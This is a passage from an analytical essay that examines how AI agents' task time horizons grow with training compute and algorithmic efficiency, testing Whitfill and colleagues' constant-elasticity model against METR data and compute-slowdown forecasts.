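Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute is assumed to multiply the horizon by four, and training compute grows fivefold a year. If the horizon grows fourfold in a year, effective compute must have grown tenfold, so efficiency must have doubled. If the horizon grows sixteenfold, effective compute must have grown a hundredfold, so efficiency must have risen twentyfold. The gain per tenfold is four in both cases, and would be four for any horizon data, because it was assumed. Whitfill and colleagues derived their efficiency estimate of about 3.5-fold a year from horizon growth in this way, so it cannot be used to test whether the gain is constant.

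Estimates from benchmark scores have part of the same problem. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.352 points a year before the spring of 2024 and by 0.689 points a year afterwards. With k fixed at 0.168, those rates imply that effective compute grew 8-fold a year before that point and 60-fold a year after it. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, efficiency growth must have risen from 1.6-fold to 12-fold a year. This calculation attributes to efficiency any capability growth that training compute does not explain, so it provides no separate evidence that methods improved faster.

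Benchmark capability also tracks horizons closely. In the same study, a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon explained 85% of the variation between models. Dividing horizon growth by effective compute growth inferred from benchmarks therefore mostly tests whether horizons have grown in step with benchmark scores, and provides little evidence about whether they have grown faster than the inputs.

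A real test must estimate efficiency from something other than the capabilities in question, such as text prediction or controlled training experiments. Both kinds of evidence above stop in 2023 and leave out post-training, so they miss the period and the kind of training that matter most for the acceleration. The price estimate covers newer models, but it holds benchmark scores fixed and is about the cost of running models.

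### Low, central and high cases

The table multiplies yearly growth in training compute by yearly growth in efficiency.

| Case | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4× | 2× | 8× | 0.9 |
| Central | 5× | 3× | 15× | 1.2 |
| High | 6× | 10× | 60× | 1.8 |

The compute figures are Epoch's central estimate and the two ends of its 90% interval. For efficiency, the low case uses roughly what Gundlach and colleagues found, and the high case uses Ho's guess with post-training included. The central case uses the threefold estimate from text prediction because it does not depend on horizons or agent benchmarks. For recent agents, this estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, since it leaves out post-training. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms,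 then rounds down to tenfold a year, which is between the low and central cases.

These are averages over several years, and growth since 2024 could have been outside the range. If training compute stayed flat for a year while efficiency tripled, effective compute grew threefold that year, well below the low case. If the benchmark calculation is right, growth sped up from the low case to the high case in spring 2024.

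## The horizon gain per tenfold increase, before and after 2024

If compute and efficiency grew at roughly their central estimated rates, each tenfold increase in effective compute from 2019 to 2025 came with a time horizon about three times as long. At the same rates, each tenfold increase since 2024 has come with a horizon eight to twelve times as long. Either the gain per tenfold increase has risen, or effective compute has also grown faster since 2024. The evidence on compute and efficiency growth is too weak to rule out the second explanation.

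### Calculating the gain

Suppose the horizon grows by a factor of H in a year while effective compute grows by a factor of E. Effective compute then gains log₁₀(E) orders of magnitude that year. If each of them multiplies the horizon by g, the horizon grows by g raised to the power log₁₀(E). Setting this equal to H and taking logarithms gives

log₁₀(g) = log₁₀(H) / log₁₀(E)

The right-hand side is the elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The gain per tenfold increase is ten raised to this power. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. With an elasticity of 1, the horizon grows in proportion to effective compute, so the gain is ten.

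Doubling times give the same answer with less arithmetic. A quantity that doubles every T days grows by 0.301 × 365/T orders of magnitude a year, and the constants cancel in the division:

elasticity = doubling time of effective compute / doubling time of the horizon

Whitfill and colleagues derived a more general version, which assumes only that the horizon is a smooth function of effective compute. In their version, the horizon's growth rate equals the elasticity times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. This holds at each moment, even if the elasticity changes over time, whereas dividing horizon growth by effective compute growth over several years gives an average elasticity.

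Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe strong disagreement among AI forecasters about how far horizons grow superexponentially in effective compute, meaning that the elasticity rises and each tenfold increase brings a larger gain than the one before. They consider this a big weakness of forecasts based on horizons, because different answers lead to very different dates.

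### The gain in each period

The calculation requires a single growth rate for effective compute over the whole period. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's long-run range, and efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. That is 1.13 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 97 days. A horizon that doubles every 196 days then has an elasticity of 97/196, or 0.50, and grows 3.1-fold for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

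The table repeats this calculation for METR's other doubling times, and for the low and high input cases of 8-fold and 60-fold growth a year. The brackets show the ranges implied by METR's 95% intervals for the doubling times, where METR gave them. If training compute grew fivefold a year instead of 4.5-fold, the values in the middle column would be less than 10% lower.

| Horizon data | Doubling time | Gain if effective compute grows 8× a year | Gain at 13.5× a year | Gain at 60× a year |
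|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 4.2 (3.5–5.6) | 3.1 (2.7–4.0) | 2.1 (1.9–2.4) |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 8.5 (5.7–14) | 5.5 (4.0–8.1) | 3.0 (2.4–3.8) |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 13 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 23 | 12 | 5.0 |

The gains in the last row increase more sharply than the growth rate because the gain is an exponential function of the elasticity. In the middle column, the elasticity rises from 0.50 to 1.09, a factor of 2.2, while the gain rises fourfold. Errors in the growth rate are magnified in the same way. Lengthening the 89-day doubling time by 10%, about the most that ErnestScribbler found in any variation, lowers the gain from 12 to a little under 10.

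Correcting for the likely errors in recent horizons also lowers the last figure. The alternative estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 lengthen the doubling time since GPT-4o from 88 days to 97 or 105, which lowers the gain to 10 or 8. These gains are close to the 7.7 from the update by Kinniment and colleagues, so about 8 to 12 is a reasonable range for the gain since 2024 at central input rates.

The first row includes the fast recent years, so it is an imperfect measure of the gain before 2024. The historical doubling time of 210 days that ryan_greenblatt gave would imply a gain of 2.9. The same post's figures for single years imply 3.4 in 2024 and 5.3 in 2025. By these figures, the gain rose only slightly in 2024, and most of the increase came in 2025.

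Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a model of AI systems improving AI software, offers a simpler calculation. It puts recent growth in effective training compute at about tenfold a year. If so, the gain per tenfold increase equals the yearly growth of the horizon, which is 3.6-fold over the long run and 10-fold to 17-fold recently. *METR Time Horizons* also notes that tenfold growth in horizons has matched tenfold growth in effective compute. It calls the match "a bit suspicious" but leans towards coincidence, partly because horizons used to grow more slowly than effective compute.

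### When the ranges overlap

Uncertainty about the growth rate of effective compute matters much less if it applies equally to both periods. If effective compute has always grown 60-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold, both gains are lower, but the elasticity since 2024 is still 2.2 times the elasticity since 2019. The growth rate cancels out, so the comparison depends only on the ratio of the two horizon doubling times, 196/89.

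The evidence for a rise then depends on METR's measurements alone. In every column, the intervals for models since 2019 and since 2023 just fail to overlap, because the doubling-time interval since 2019 starts at 162 days and the one since 2023 ends at 161. But the two intervals come from different task suites. On METR's first suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. At 13.5-fold growth, that gives a gain of 3.9. Its interval of 2.9 to 5.7 covers most of the 2.7 to 4.0 interval for models since 2019.

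Even so, the overlap overstates the doubt about whether growth sped up. METR says its intervals describe how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The estimates for the two periods share tasks and models, so many of the errors would shift both in the same direction. But METR gave no interval for models since 2024, the period when the gain looks largest and the data cover the shortest time.

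The ranges overlap much more if growth in effective compute also sped up. If effective compute grew 8-fold a year in the long run and 60-fold a year after 2024, as the calculation from benchmark scores suggested, the gain was 4.2 before 2024 and has been between 3.7 and 5.0 since. This shows no clear change, and the whole later range lies within the 3.5 to 5.6 that METR's interval allows for the earlier period. However, the calculation is partly circular, so it isn't independent evidence that the gain stayed constant.

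Effective compute may also have grown more slowly after 2024, which would make the rise in the gain larger. If it grew 13.5-fold a year before 2024 and 8-fold a year afterwards, the gain rose from 3.1 to at least 13. According to Ho, capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. If training compute stayed constant while efficiency tripled and the horizon grew tenfold, the gain was about 127. It is more plausible that efficiency grew much more than threefold that year, or that something outside the usual definition of effective compute lengthened horizons.

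### How much extra growth needs explaining

If the elasticity has instead stayed at its long-run value of 0.50, faster horizon growth requires faster growth in effective compute. If horizons now double every 3.6 months rather than every 196 days, they grow 1.8 times as fast, so effective compute must gain 2.02 orders of magnitude a year rather than 1.13. That is about 105-fold growth a year. With training compute still growing 4.5-fold a year, efficiency must grow about 23-fold rather than threefold.

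The required efficiency depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Horizon doubling time | Effective compute needed for a constant gain | Efficiency needed |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 13.5× a year | 3× a year |
| 140 days | 38× a year | 8.5× a year |
| 131 days | 49× a year | 11× a year |
| 3.6 months | 105× a year | 23× a year |
| 89 days | 310× a year | 69× a year |

The 140-day row corresponds to a smaller estimate of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024 and estimates it at 40%, compared with 90% for the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 40% acceleration shortens a 196-day doubling time to 140 days. Efficiency growth of 8.5-fold a year would then be enough, slightly less than Ho's 2026 guess of tenfold, which included post-training.

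Whether known inputs can explain the acceleration therefore depends on which doubling time is right. Efficiency growth of about tenfold a year would account for doubling times as short as about 130 days. A doubling time of 3.6 months would need 23-fold growth a year, which is well above Ho's central guess but within the 80% interval of 2 to 50. Growth of 69-fold a year is outside that interval.

The explanation requires both fast efficiency growth today and much slower growth before 2024. If efficiency had been growing tenfold a year all along, the long-run elasticity would be lower than 0.50, and efficiency would have to grow even faster now to keep the gain constant. The independent estimates from text prediction support a slow rate before 2024, but they end in 2023, so they don't provide a comparable rate for the later period.

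Measured in horizon length, the excess is large but still looks like a few years of ordinary progress. At a constant gain of 3.1 and constant inputs, the horizon would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew tenfold a year, which leaves a factor of 2.8 unexplained each year, or nearly 8 after two years. *METR Time Horizons* reaches a similar figure of about 10 by comparing two years of doubling every 3.5 months with two years at the old rate. Growing by another factor of 10 at the old rate would take about two more years.

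### Regressions on released models

A more direct approach is to plot each model's horizon against its training compute, as the forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* did in 2025, using METR's horizons and Epoch AI's compute estimates. The fitted line has a slope of 0.694 on logarithmic scales, so a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a horizon about five times as long. The line accounts for 73% of the variation between models (R² = 0.73). Horizons correlated more closely with release date than with training compute.

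Restricting the data to OpenAI's GPT models gives a slope of 0.509, meaning the time horizon grows 3.2-fold for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The fit is much better, but there are only four of these models, and a straight line usually fits well when so few points all rise together.

Both slopes include the effect of better algorithms. For example, Qwen2 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. Later models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the regression attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, which the post acknowledges with "kind of" in its title.

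The slopes can be roughly corrected if horizons depend on effective compute. With 4.5-fold growth in training compute and threefold growth in efficiency, each tenfold increase in training compute comes with another 0.73 orders of magnitude from efficiency, so effective compute rises by 1.73 orders of magnitude. Dividing the slopes by 1.73 gives elasticities of 0.40 and 0.29, which means horizons grow by factors of 2.5 and 2.0 for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

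These figures are lower than the 3.1 from dividing growth rates. One likely reason is error in the compute estimates, because noise in the horizontal-axis variable flattens a regression line. Dividing the slope by 1.73 may also be too strong a correction. If training compute among the chosen models grew faster than 4.5-fold a year, algorithms had less time to improve during each tenfold increase, and the divisor should be smaller.

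One commenter attributed the loose fit partly to the focus on frontier models. Leading models released around the same time tend to have similar amounts of compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of release date. Training models of many sizes with equally good methods would give a cleaner estimate.

The regressions are also little evidence about the period since 2024, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates at the time for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4. Another commenter pointed out that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie above a line through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both newer models had extra training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to its scores. Their position above the line fits with a higher gain since 2024, but two models are not much evidence, and their developers may have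 had better methods.

### Fixed algorithms, successive releases and total R&D

"The gain from ten times the compute" can mean three things, and the figures for them differ by more than a factor of three, even for the same years.

Increasing training compute with the algorithms fixed gives the smallest gain. If training compute and efficiency are interchangeable, as the definition of effective compute assumes, this equals the gain per tenfold increase in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.454 from models trained with the same methods, which means the time horizon multiplies by about 2.8 for each tenfold increase in training compute.

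The gain across successive releases is larger because algorithms improve between releases. The regression on all models gives a gain of about 5, and dividing the long-run growth of horizons by 4.5-fold growth in training compute gives 7.2.

The gain is even larger, close to tenfold, when compute means a developer's total R&D compute, which includes experiments. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's total R&D compute and the horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so the elasticity is close to 1. Part of the difference from 7.2 comes from their lower estimate of compute growth, which is three to four times a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, instead of 4.5.

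| What grows tenfold | What happens to algorithms | Horizon gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for one recipe | Stay the same | About 2.8 |
| Training compute across releases | Improve over the same years | About 5 to 7 |
| OpenAI's total R&D compute | Improve over the same years, partly through experiments using this compute | About 10 |

Mixing these up makes forecasts badly wrong. A developer who trains an existing recipe with ten times the compute should expect the small gain, not a tenfold longer horizon. Applying the fivefold gain seen across releases to effective compute counts algorithmic progress twice. With effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year, this would predict sixfold annual growth in horizons, compared with 3.6-fold in METR's long-run data.

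The forum post's own forecast depends on this distinction. Extending its fitted line to tasks that take a person 100 years gives a requirement of about 10³⁵ operations, far more than the 10³¹ given in the post as an optimistic limit for one training run. The forecast assumes that algorithms will keep improving by the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows more slowly while research continues at the same pace, each tenfold increase will come with more algorithmic progress and a larger gain in time horizon.

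### GPT-4 to GPT-5

Comparing two models avoids fitting a trend, though it still requires an estimate of effective compute. On METR's enlarged suite, the horizon rises 61-fold, from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, models effective compute as rising about 10,000-fold between the two. Dividing log₁₀(61), which is 1.79, by log₁₀(10,000), which is 4, gives an elasticity of 0.45, so the horizon grows 2.8-fold for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

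This is close to the 2.8 from models with fixed algorithms, but the agreement is less certain because the gain depends on imprecise horizon estimates and on the task suite. METR's intervals for the horizon are 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Combining opposite ends of these intervals gives gains from 2.0 to 4.2, though shared errors probably make that range too wide. On the first suite, where the horizon rose only from 5.4 to 138 minutes, the gain was 2.3.

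The gain depends even more on the figure of four orders of magnitude. A 10,000-fold increase in effective compute over the 29 months between the two releases is about 45-fold a year. At 13.5-fold a year, effective compute would have risen only about 540-fold between the two models, and the gain per tenfold increase would be 4.5.

A moderate average gain over the 29 months is also compatible with a large rise in the gain within that period. GPT-4o came out near the middle of the period, and its horizon on the new suite is about five minutes. If the four orders of magnitude of effective compute were spread evenly over time, the horizon grew by a factor of about 1.2 per tenfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and about 6 from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The even spread is an assumption, however, and GPT-4o's interval of 3 to 10 minutes allows for a less abrupt change.

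The estimate of effective compute is partly independent of METR's horizons. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses horizons to determine how much effective compute AI will need to fully automate coding. It calculates the effective compute of past models from training compute and the growth of software efficiency, so horizons do not directly determine it. The project set some parameters using data on how quickly it becomes cheaper to reach a given capability, and it describes others as intuitive guesses. The 10,000-fold figure therefore depends on other measures of capability, which have tended to rise in step with horizons.

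Most of the 10,000-fold increase must also come from efficiency. Epoch AI gives a low-precision estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. GPT-5 used about 10²⁶ if it had a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, or less than 6.4 × 10²⁵ if Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right. If the original GPT-4 used about as much as GPT-4 Turbo, training compute rose at most about 4.5-fold, so efficiency must have improved at least 2,200-fold in 29 months, or about 24-fold a year. That is close to the 23-fold a year needed to keep the gain constant with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. The pair therefore supports a constant gain only if efficiency improved that fast, and this assumption most needs independent evidence.

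## The argument that the gain is constant, and its test on Llama and Qwen models

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues published the main theoretical argument that the gain stays constant as effective compute rises. They derived this from the steady growth of horizons and compute since 2019, then tested it on two families of openly available language models, Llama and Qwen.

### The assumptions

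Their model starts from the assumption that a model's horizon depends only on its effective compute:

Y = F(A · C)

Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is some smooth function. F could be steep at first and flatten later, or the reverse. But two models with the same effective compute must have the same horizon, whatever mix of training compute and algorithmic efficiency produced it.

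A second equation, which Whitfill and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones's work on research and growth, describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left side is how fast efficiency rises, and E is the compute a developer spends on experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more. The exponent β is positive, which means that ideas get harder to find as methods improve. If experimental compute stays fixed, efficiency therefore keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. The equation has no term for researchers.

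Now suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If efficiency grows too quickly, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. If efficiency grows too slowly, the growing supply of experiments speeds it up. Its growth settles where these effects balance:

growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

If λ/β is 1, for example, a tenfold increase in experimental compute eventually improves efficiency tenfold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of only months because compute is growing so fast, and they therefore ignore the adjustment period.

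### From steady growth to a power law

The horizon's growth rate equals the elasticity times the combined growth of training compute and efficiency. Replacing the growth of efficiency with (λ/β) times the growth of experimental compute leaves only compute on the right-hand side. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of total R&D compute, R. Both then grow as fast as R, so

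growth of Y = elasticity · (1 + λ/β) · growth of R

Kwa and colleagues provided the evidence that horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. To estimate R&D compute, Whitfill and colleagues first estimated OpenAI's spending from 2018 to 2025, using its US tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They then converted dollars into operations by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what the chips cost and how much of the time they were busy. The resulting series is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so R&D compute also seems to have grown at a constant rate.

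With Y and R both growing steadily and λ/β fixed, the elasticity must be constant too. If it had drifted upwards as models grew, horizon growth would have sped up. A function with the same elasticity everywhere is a power law:

Y = k · (A · C)^γ

where γ is the elasticity and k is a constant. Every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by 10^γ, whether the horizon starts at a minute or a day. The factor linking horizon growth to the growth of R&D compute, γ(1 + λ/β), is also constant, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. A doubling time of seven months would become 14.

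Horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate, so this factor is about 1. Given the elasticity of 0.454 from the test described below, a factor of 1 requires λ/β to be about 1.2. Whitfill and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which would make the factor 0.89. That is reasonably close to 1, although both estimates are rough.

The conclusion that compute drives horizons comes from the equations more than from the data. OpenAI's staff has also grown steadily, by about 1.6-fold a year, so a model with staff in place of compute could reproduce the same straight lines. Testing whether the elasticity is constant would not show whether compute is the cause, because, as Whitfill and colleagues point out, their results can't distinguish their model from others with a constant elasticity.

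### The test on two model families

If horizons follow a power law, plotting them against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models trained with the same methods. Models trained with better methods should lie on a higher line with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 because each family includes models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way.

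Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, using a method that METR published in July 2025. The method starts from estimates of how long a benchmark's questions take people. It assumes that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time that length doubles, which is the average on METR's own tasks, and then finds the horizon that would produce the model's actual score. For the Llama models, they also had horizons measured directly on METR's tasks, but they recommend giving these less weight because they were measured less carefully than usual. They left out the smallest Qwen model on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, because even the next smallest did little better than guessing.

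This produced 30 points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all the points, but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the combinations.

The points level off for the largest models, which have shorter horizons than the line predicts. One possible reason is that Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text. Efficient training uses more text for larger models, and developers of the models METR tested probably kept closer to a fixed ratio of text to parameters. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a scaling law to calculate each model's loss, then worked out the least compute that could have achieved it. The correction matters most for the small models, which had far more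 text than was efficient for their size. It raised R² to 0.949.

The corrected data give an elasticity of 0.454, or a gain of about 2.8. This estimate is more direct than any regression across successive releases, because better methods can't account for the slope.

### How strongly the test supports a constant elasticity

R² is poor at detecting a gradual bend, so a value of 0.95 is weaker support for a straight line than it sounds. Suppose the elasticity fell steadily over the range of the data, from twice its average at the bottom to zero at the top. If the points were evenly spread, a straight line would still have an R² of about 0.94.

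Whitfill and colleagues checked for a bend by fitting a curve whose elasticity can change with compute:

elasticity = b · C^ρ

If ρ is zero, the elasticity is constant. Their estimate of ρ was negative, so each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller factor than the last. The curve raised R² to 0.972. An extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat, but this one explained almost half of the variation that the straight line had missed. They call this weak evidence for a falling elasticity, which seems fair because they had only two model families and the 30 points reuse the same few models on different benchmarks.

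The inferred horizons also depend on the assumed steepness of 0.6. Suppose all the questions in a benchmark take people about the same time, and a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's log-odds of success by 1.2. A steepness of 0.6 implies that the horizon has doubled twice, which gives an elasticity of 0.6. If the true steepness is 1.2, the horizon has doubled only once and the elasticity is 0.3.

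When METR applied the method to its own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the horizons measured in full. On GPQA and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the method gave faster growth in horizons from model to model than more detailed data did. The same error here would make 0.454 too high. METR also warned of large errors for models whose horizons are far from the length of a benchmark's typical question. In a family of models of very different sizes, those are likely to be the smallest and largest, which affect the slope most.

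The two families have similar slopes, which fits the idea that better methods raise the line without changing its slope. But this is an easy test of that idea, because both families are modern Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found gains that grow with scale mainly in the earlier switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

### The implied growth in efficiency

Whitfill and colleagues used the elasticity, 0.454, to estimate how fast methods have improved. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by about 0.52 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing that by the elasticity gives yearly growth in effective compute of 1.14 orders of magnitude, or about 14-fold. If training compute grew about fourfold a year, efficiency must have grown roughly 3.5-fold a year, which is their published estimate.

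The estimate's 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. It is wide partly because the calculation divides by the elasticity and then converts orders of magnitude back into a multiple. The calculation gives less than twofold growth a year at an elasticity of 0.6, and 13-fold at 0.3. Whitfill and colleagues note that their estimate matches the one from text prediction and has the advantage of including post-training. However, the match is weak evidence for either rate, because the interval also includes Ho's later guess of tenfold.

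### Research labour

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their model, and they defend this assumption at greater length than any other. They consider it plausible that compute limits progress more than labour does, and the assumption keeps the link between compute and horizons simple. In an appendix, they add labour as a second research input and calculate that, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They also expect hiring to slow if compute growth does, since both depend on investment, and slower hiring would bring the effect back towards 50%.

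This works for human staff, whose numbers grow slowly compared with compute. AI agents that do research could make the effective workforce grow much faster. If effective labour grew tenfold a year and R&D compute 3.5-fold, the formula in the appendix implies that halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by only about a quarter.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. They claim the model is accurate only until one begins. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that extra labour has already made AI progress about twice as fast without running short of compute for experiments. If so, compute was not the only research input that mattered in 2026. Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become the bottleneck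 later, so the assumption that only compute matters could be wrong now and become more accurate as AI labour grows.

### Training compute and experiments

The model also needs training and experimental compute to grow at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues show that the error from dropping this assumption is proportional to

(s_E − (λ/β) · s_C) · (growth of C − growth of E)

where s_E and s_C are the shares of R&D compute that go to experiments and training. The error disappears if both kinds of compute grow equally fast, or if the first bracket is zero. They consider both conditions plausible. With λ/β near 1, however, the first bracket is zero only if training and experiments use about the same amount of compute. Elsewhere in the paper they take training to be a tenth of the total, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. The first bracket is then about 0.8, so the simplification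 depends on equal growth.

Training compute and experimental compute probably did not grow equally in 2025, when, according to Ho, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. With an elasticity of 0.454 and λ/β at 0.95, the model predicts that the horizon grows 1.8-fold in a year if training compute stays flat and experimental compute grows fourfold, and 3.4-fold if both grow fourfold. METR's recent doubling times imply growth of tenfold or more a year. Allowing for flat training compute therefore makes the recent acceleration harder to explain with the model.

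### Older models as stand-ins for agents

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and their developers trained them mainly to predict text. The agents with the longest horizons since then have had much more reinforcement learning. In the model, a unit of training compute has the same effect whichever kind of training it is used for. This assumption can't be tested on Llama and Qwen because the mix of training doesn't vary within either family.

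Commenters on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* raised this problem before Whitfill and colleagues published their paper. One objected to adding the two kinds of compute together, because outsiders don't know the best ratio between them or how it changes with scale. Another expected the slope to change once reinforcement learning used as much compute as the initial training. On that view, a trend that starts years earlier and ends in 2025 would be a poor guide to later growth, and the new slope would become visible only in 2026 or 2027.

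Whitfill and colleagues advise caution about applying estimates from these two families to other models. This problem affects their forecasts less than their estimate of efficiency, because the forecasts use the overall ratio between OpenAI's horizon growth and its compute growth, not the figure of 0.454. But the forecasts still depend on that ratio staying the same after 2025.

### The constant-growth premise

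The largest problem is that the horizon did not keep growing at a constant rate. When Whitfill and colleagues published their paper, METR had not yet released its enlarged task suite, and the standard estimate of the doubling time was still seven months. METR's later estimates put recent doubling times at roughly half that, including the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported.

Under the model, at least one quantity on the right-hand side of the growth equation must also have risen. The table shows how far each would have to rise if it alone accounted for all the extra growth. The starting values assume that R&D compute historically grew 3.5-fold a year, the middle of the three-to-four range, and that horizons grew at the same rate.

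| Quantity that changes | Long-run value | Value needed for a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of R&D compute | 3.5× a year | About 9× a year |
| λ/β, the return to experiments | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Elasticity | 0.454 | 0.81 |
| Gain per tenfold, from that elasticity | 2.8 | 6.5 |

Faster growth in R&D compute probably explains part of it. Epoch AI's figures suggest that compute is growing about 4.5-fold a year at OpenAI and, by the same calculation, about sixfold at Anthropic. At those rates, horizons would grow 1.2 times as fast for OpenAI and 1.4 times as fast for Anthropic as they did when compute grew 3.5-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the historical figure comes from a different method, but neither developer's compute growth is close to ninefold a year.

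A change in λ/β would mean that experiments had become much more productive. The gain per tenfold increase in effective compute could then still be constant, and the acceleration would come from faster growth in efficiency. If the elasticity rose instead, the gain would no longer be constant. METR's horizons alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data makes a rising elasticity less likely, at least for models trained with a fixed method. If anything, the elasticity fell with scale in those families. With compute growing steadily, a falling elasticity would have slowed horizon growth, but METR found that growth sped up. The levelling off may be an accident of looking at only two families and a few benchmarks. If it isn't, changes in how developers train or use their models must have more than made up for it.

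Whitfill and colleagues limited their empirical claim to 2019–2025 and warned that the relationship might not hold afterwards. But they expected it to hold because horizons had followed a power law over many orders of magnitude of compute, and they inferred the power law from steady growth. Faster growth undermines that inference but doesn't refute the weaker claim that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth at any given time. The factor linking them could have risen from about 1 to 1.8 and then stayed there, in which case halving compute growth would still halve horizon growth.

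### The forecast for a compute slowdown

To forecast horizons, Whitfill and colleagues multiplied the historical ratio of horizon growth to compute growth by projected compute growth. They used OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as *The Information* reported them. They assumed that the growth rate from 2029 to 2030 would continue afterwards and that the computing power a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

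Agents that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Every doubling after 2028 takes longer than on the old trend, so milestones that are more doublings away are delayed longer. This is why month-long tasks are delayed by seven years at 80% reliability, compared with four at 50%. A falling elasticity would add to the delays. With the curve fitted to the Llama and Qwen data, week-long tasks arrive seven years late, compared with two under a constant elasticity.

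The forecast depends on the slowdown happening. In its write-up of Becker's talk on the model at its 2025 conference, AI Engineer notes that the chart of delays does not establish that compute growth will halve in 2028. It also distinguishes physical limits, such as power, from developers' willingness and ability to pay.

One physical reason to expect a slowdown is that larger investments take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent chips with almost no delay, while a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. The lead time rises to two to three years for investments of $10 billion to $30 billion, which require very large data centres and power plants, and to four to five years for investments of around $300 billion, which require a new chip factory.

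*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also forecasts a slowdown, but treats reinforcement learning as a one-off improvement that moved the older trend forward by about a year. After that, it expects growth in compute to slow as costs rise. A five-gigawatt site needs about $140 billion of computing equipment and another $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. It forecasts that horizons at 50% reliability will pass one month by 2030–2032, but that horizons at 80% reliability will not. Whitfill and colleagues forecast a similar date, 2033, though their model includes no one-off improvement.

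Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons only somewhat, because they thought developers would partly compensate by investing more in better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, developers can't compensate this way, because better algorithms require experimental compute, and its growth slows too.

### The forecast compared with 2026

OpenAI's projected compute stays near its trend until about 2028, so the forecast for 2026 follows the old horizon trend. If the horizon doubles every seven months and reaches a month of work (about 167 hours) sometime in 2029, it would be between about 5 and 16 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra calculated that the long-run growth rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by then, given that Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached about five hours.

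The same path would have reached about 2.5 to 8 hours at the end of May 2026. That month, METR published an estimate of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least twice the top of that range. Even the bottom of the estimate's interval is slightly above 8 hours. Estimates this long are unreliable, so the lead over the forecast could be small, but it is more likely to be at least a factor of two.

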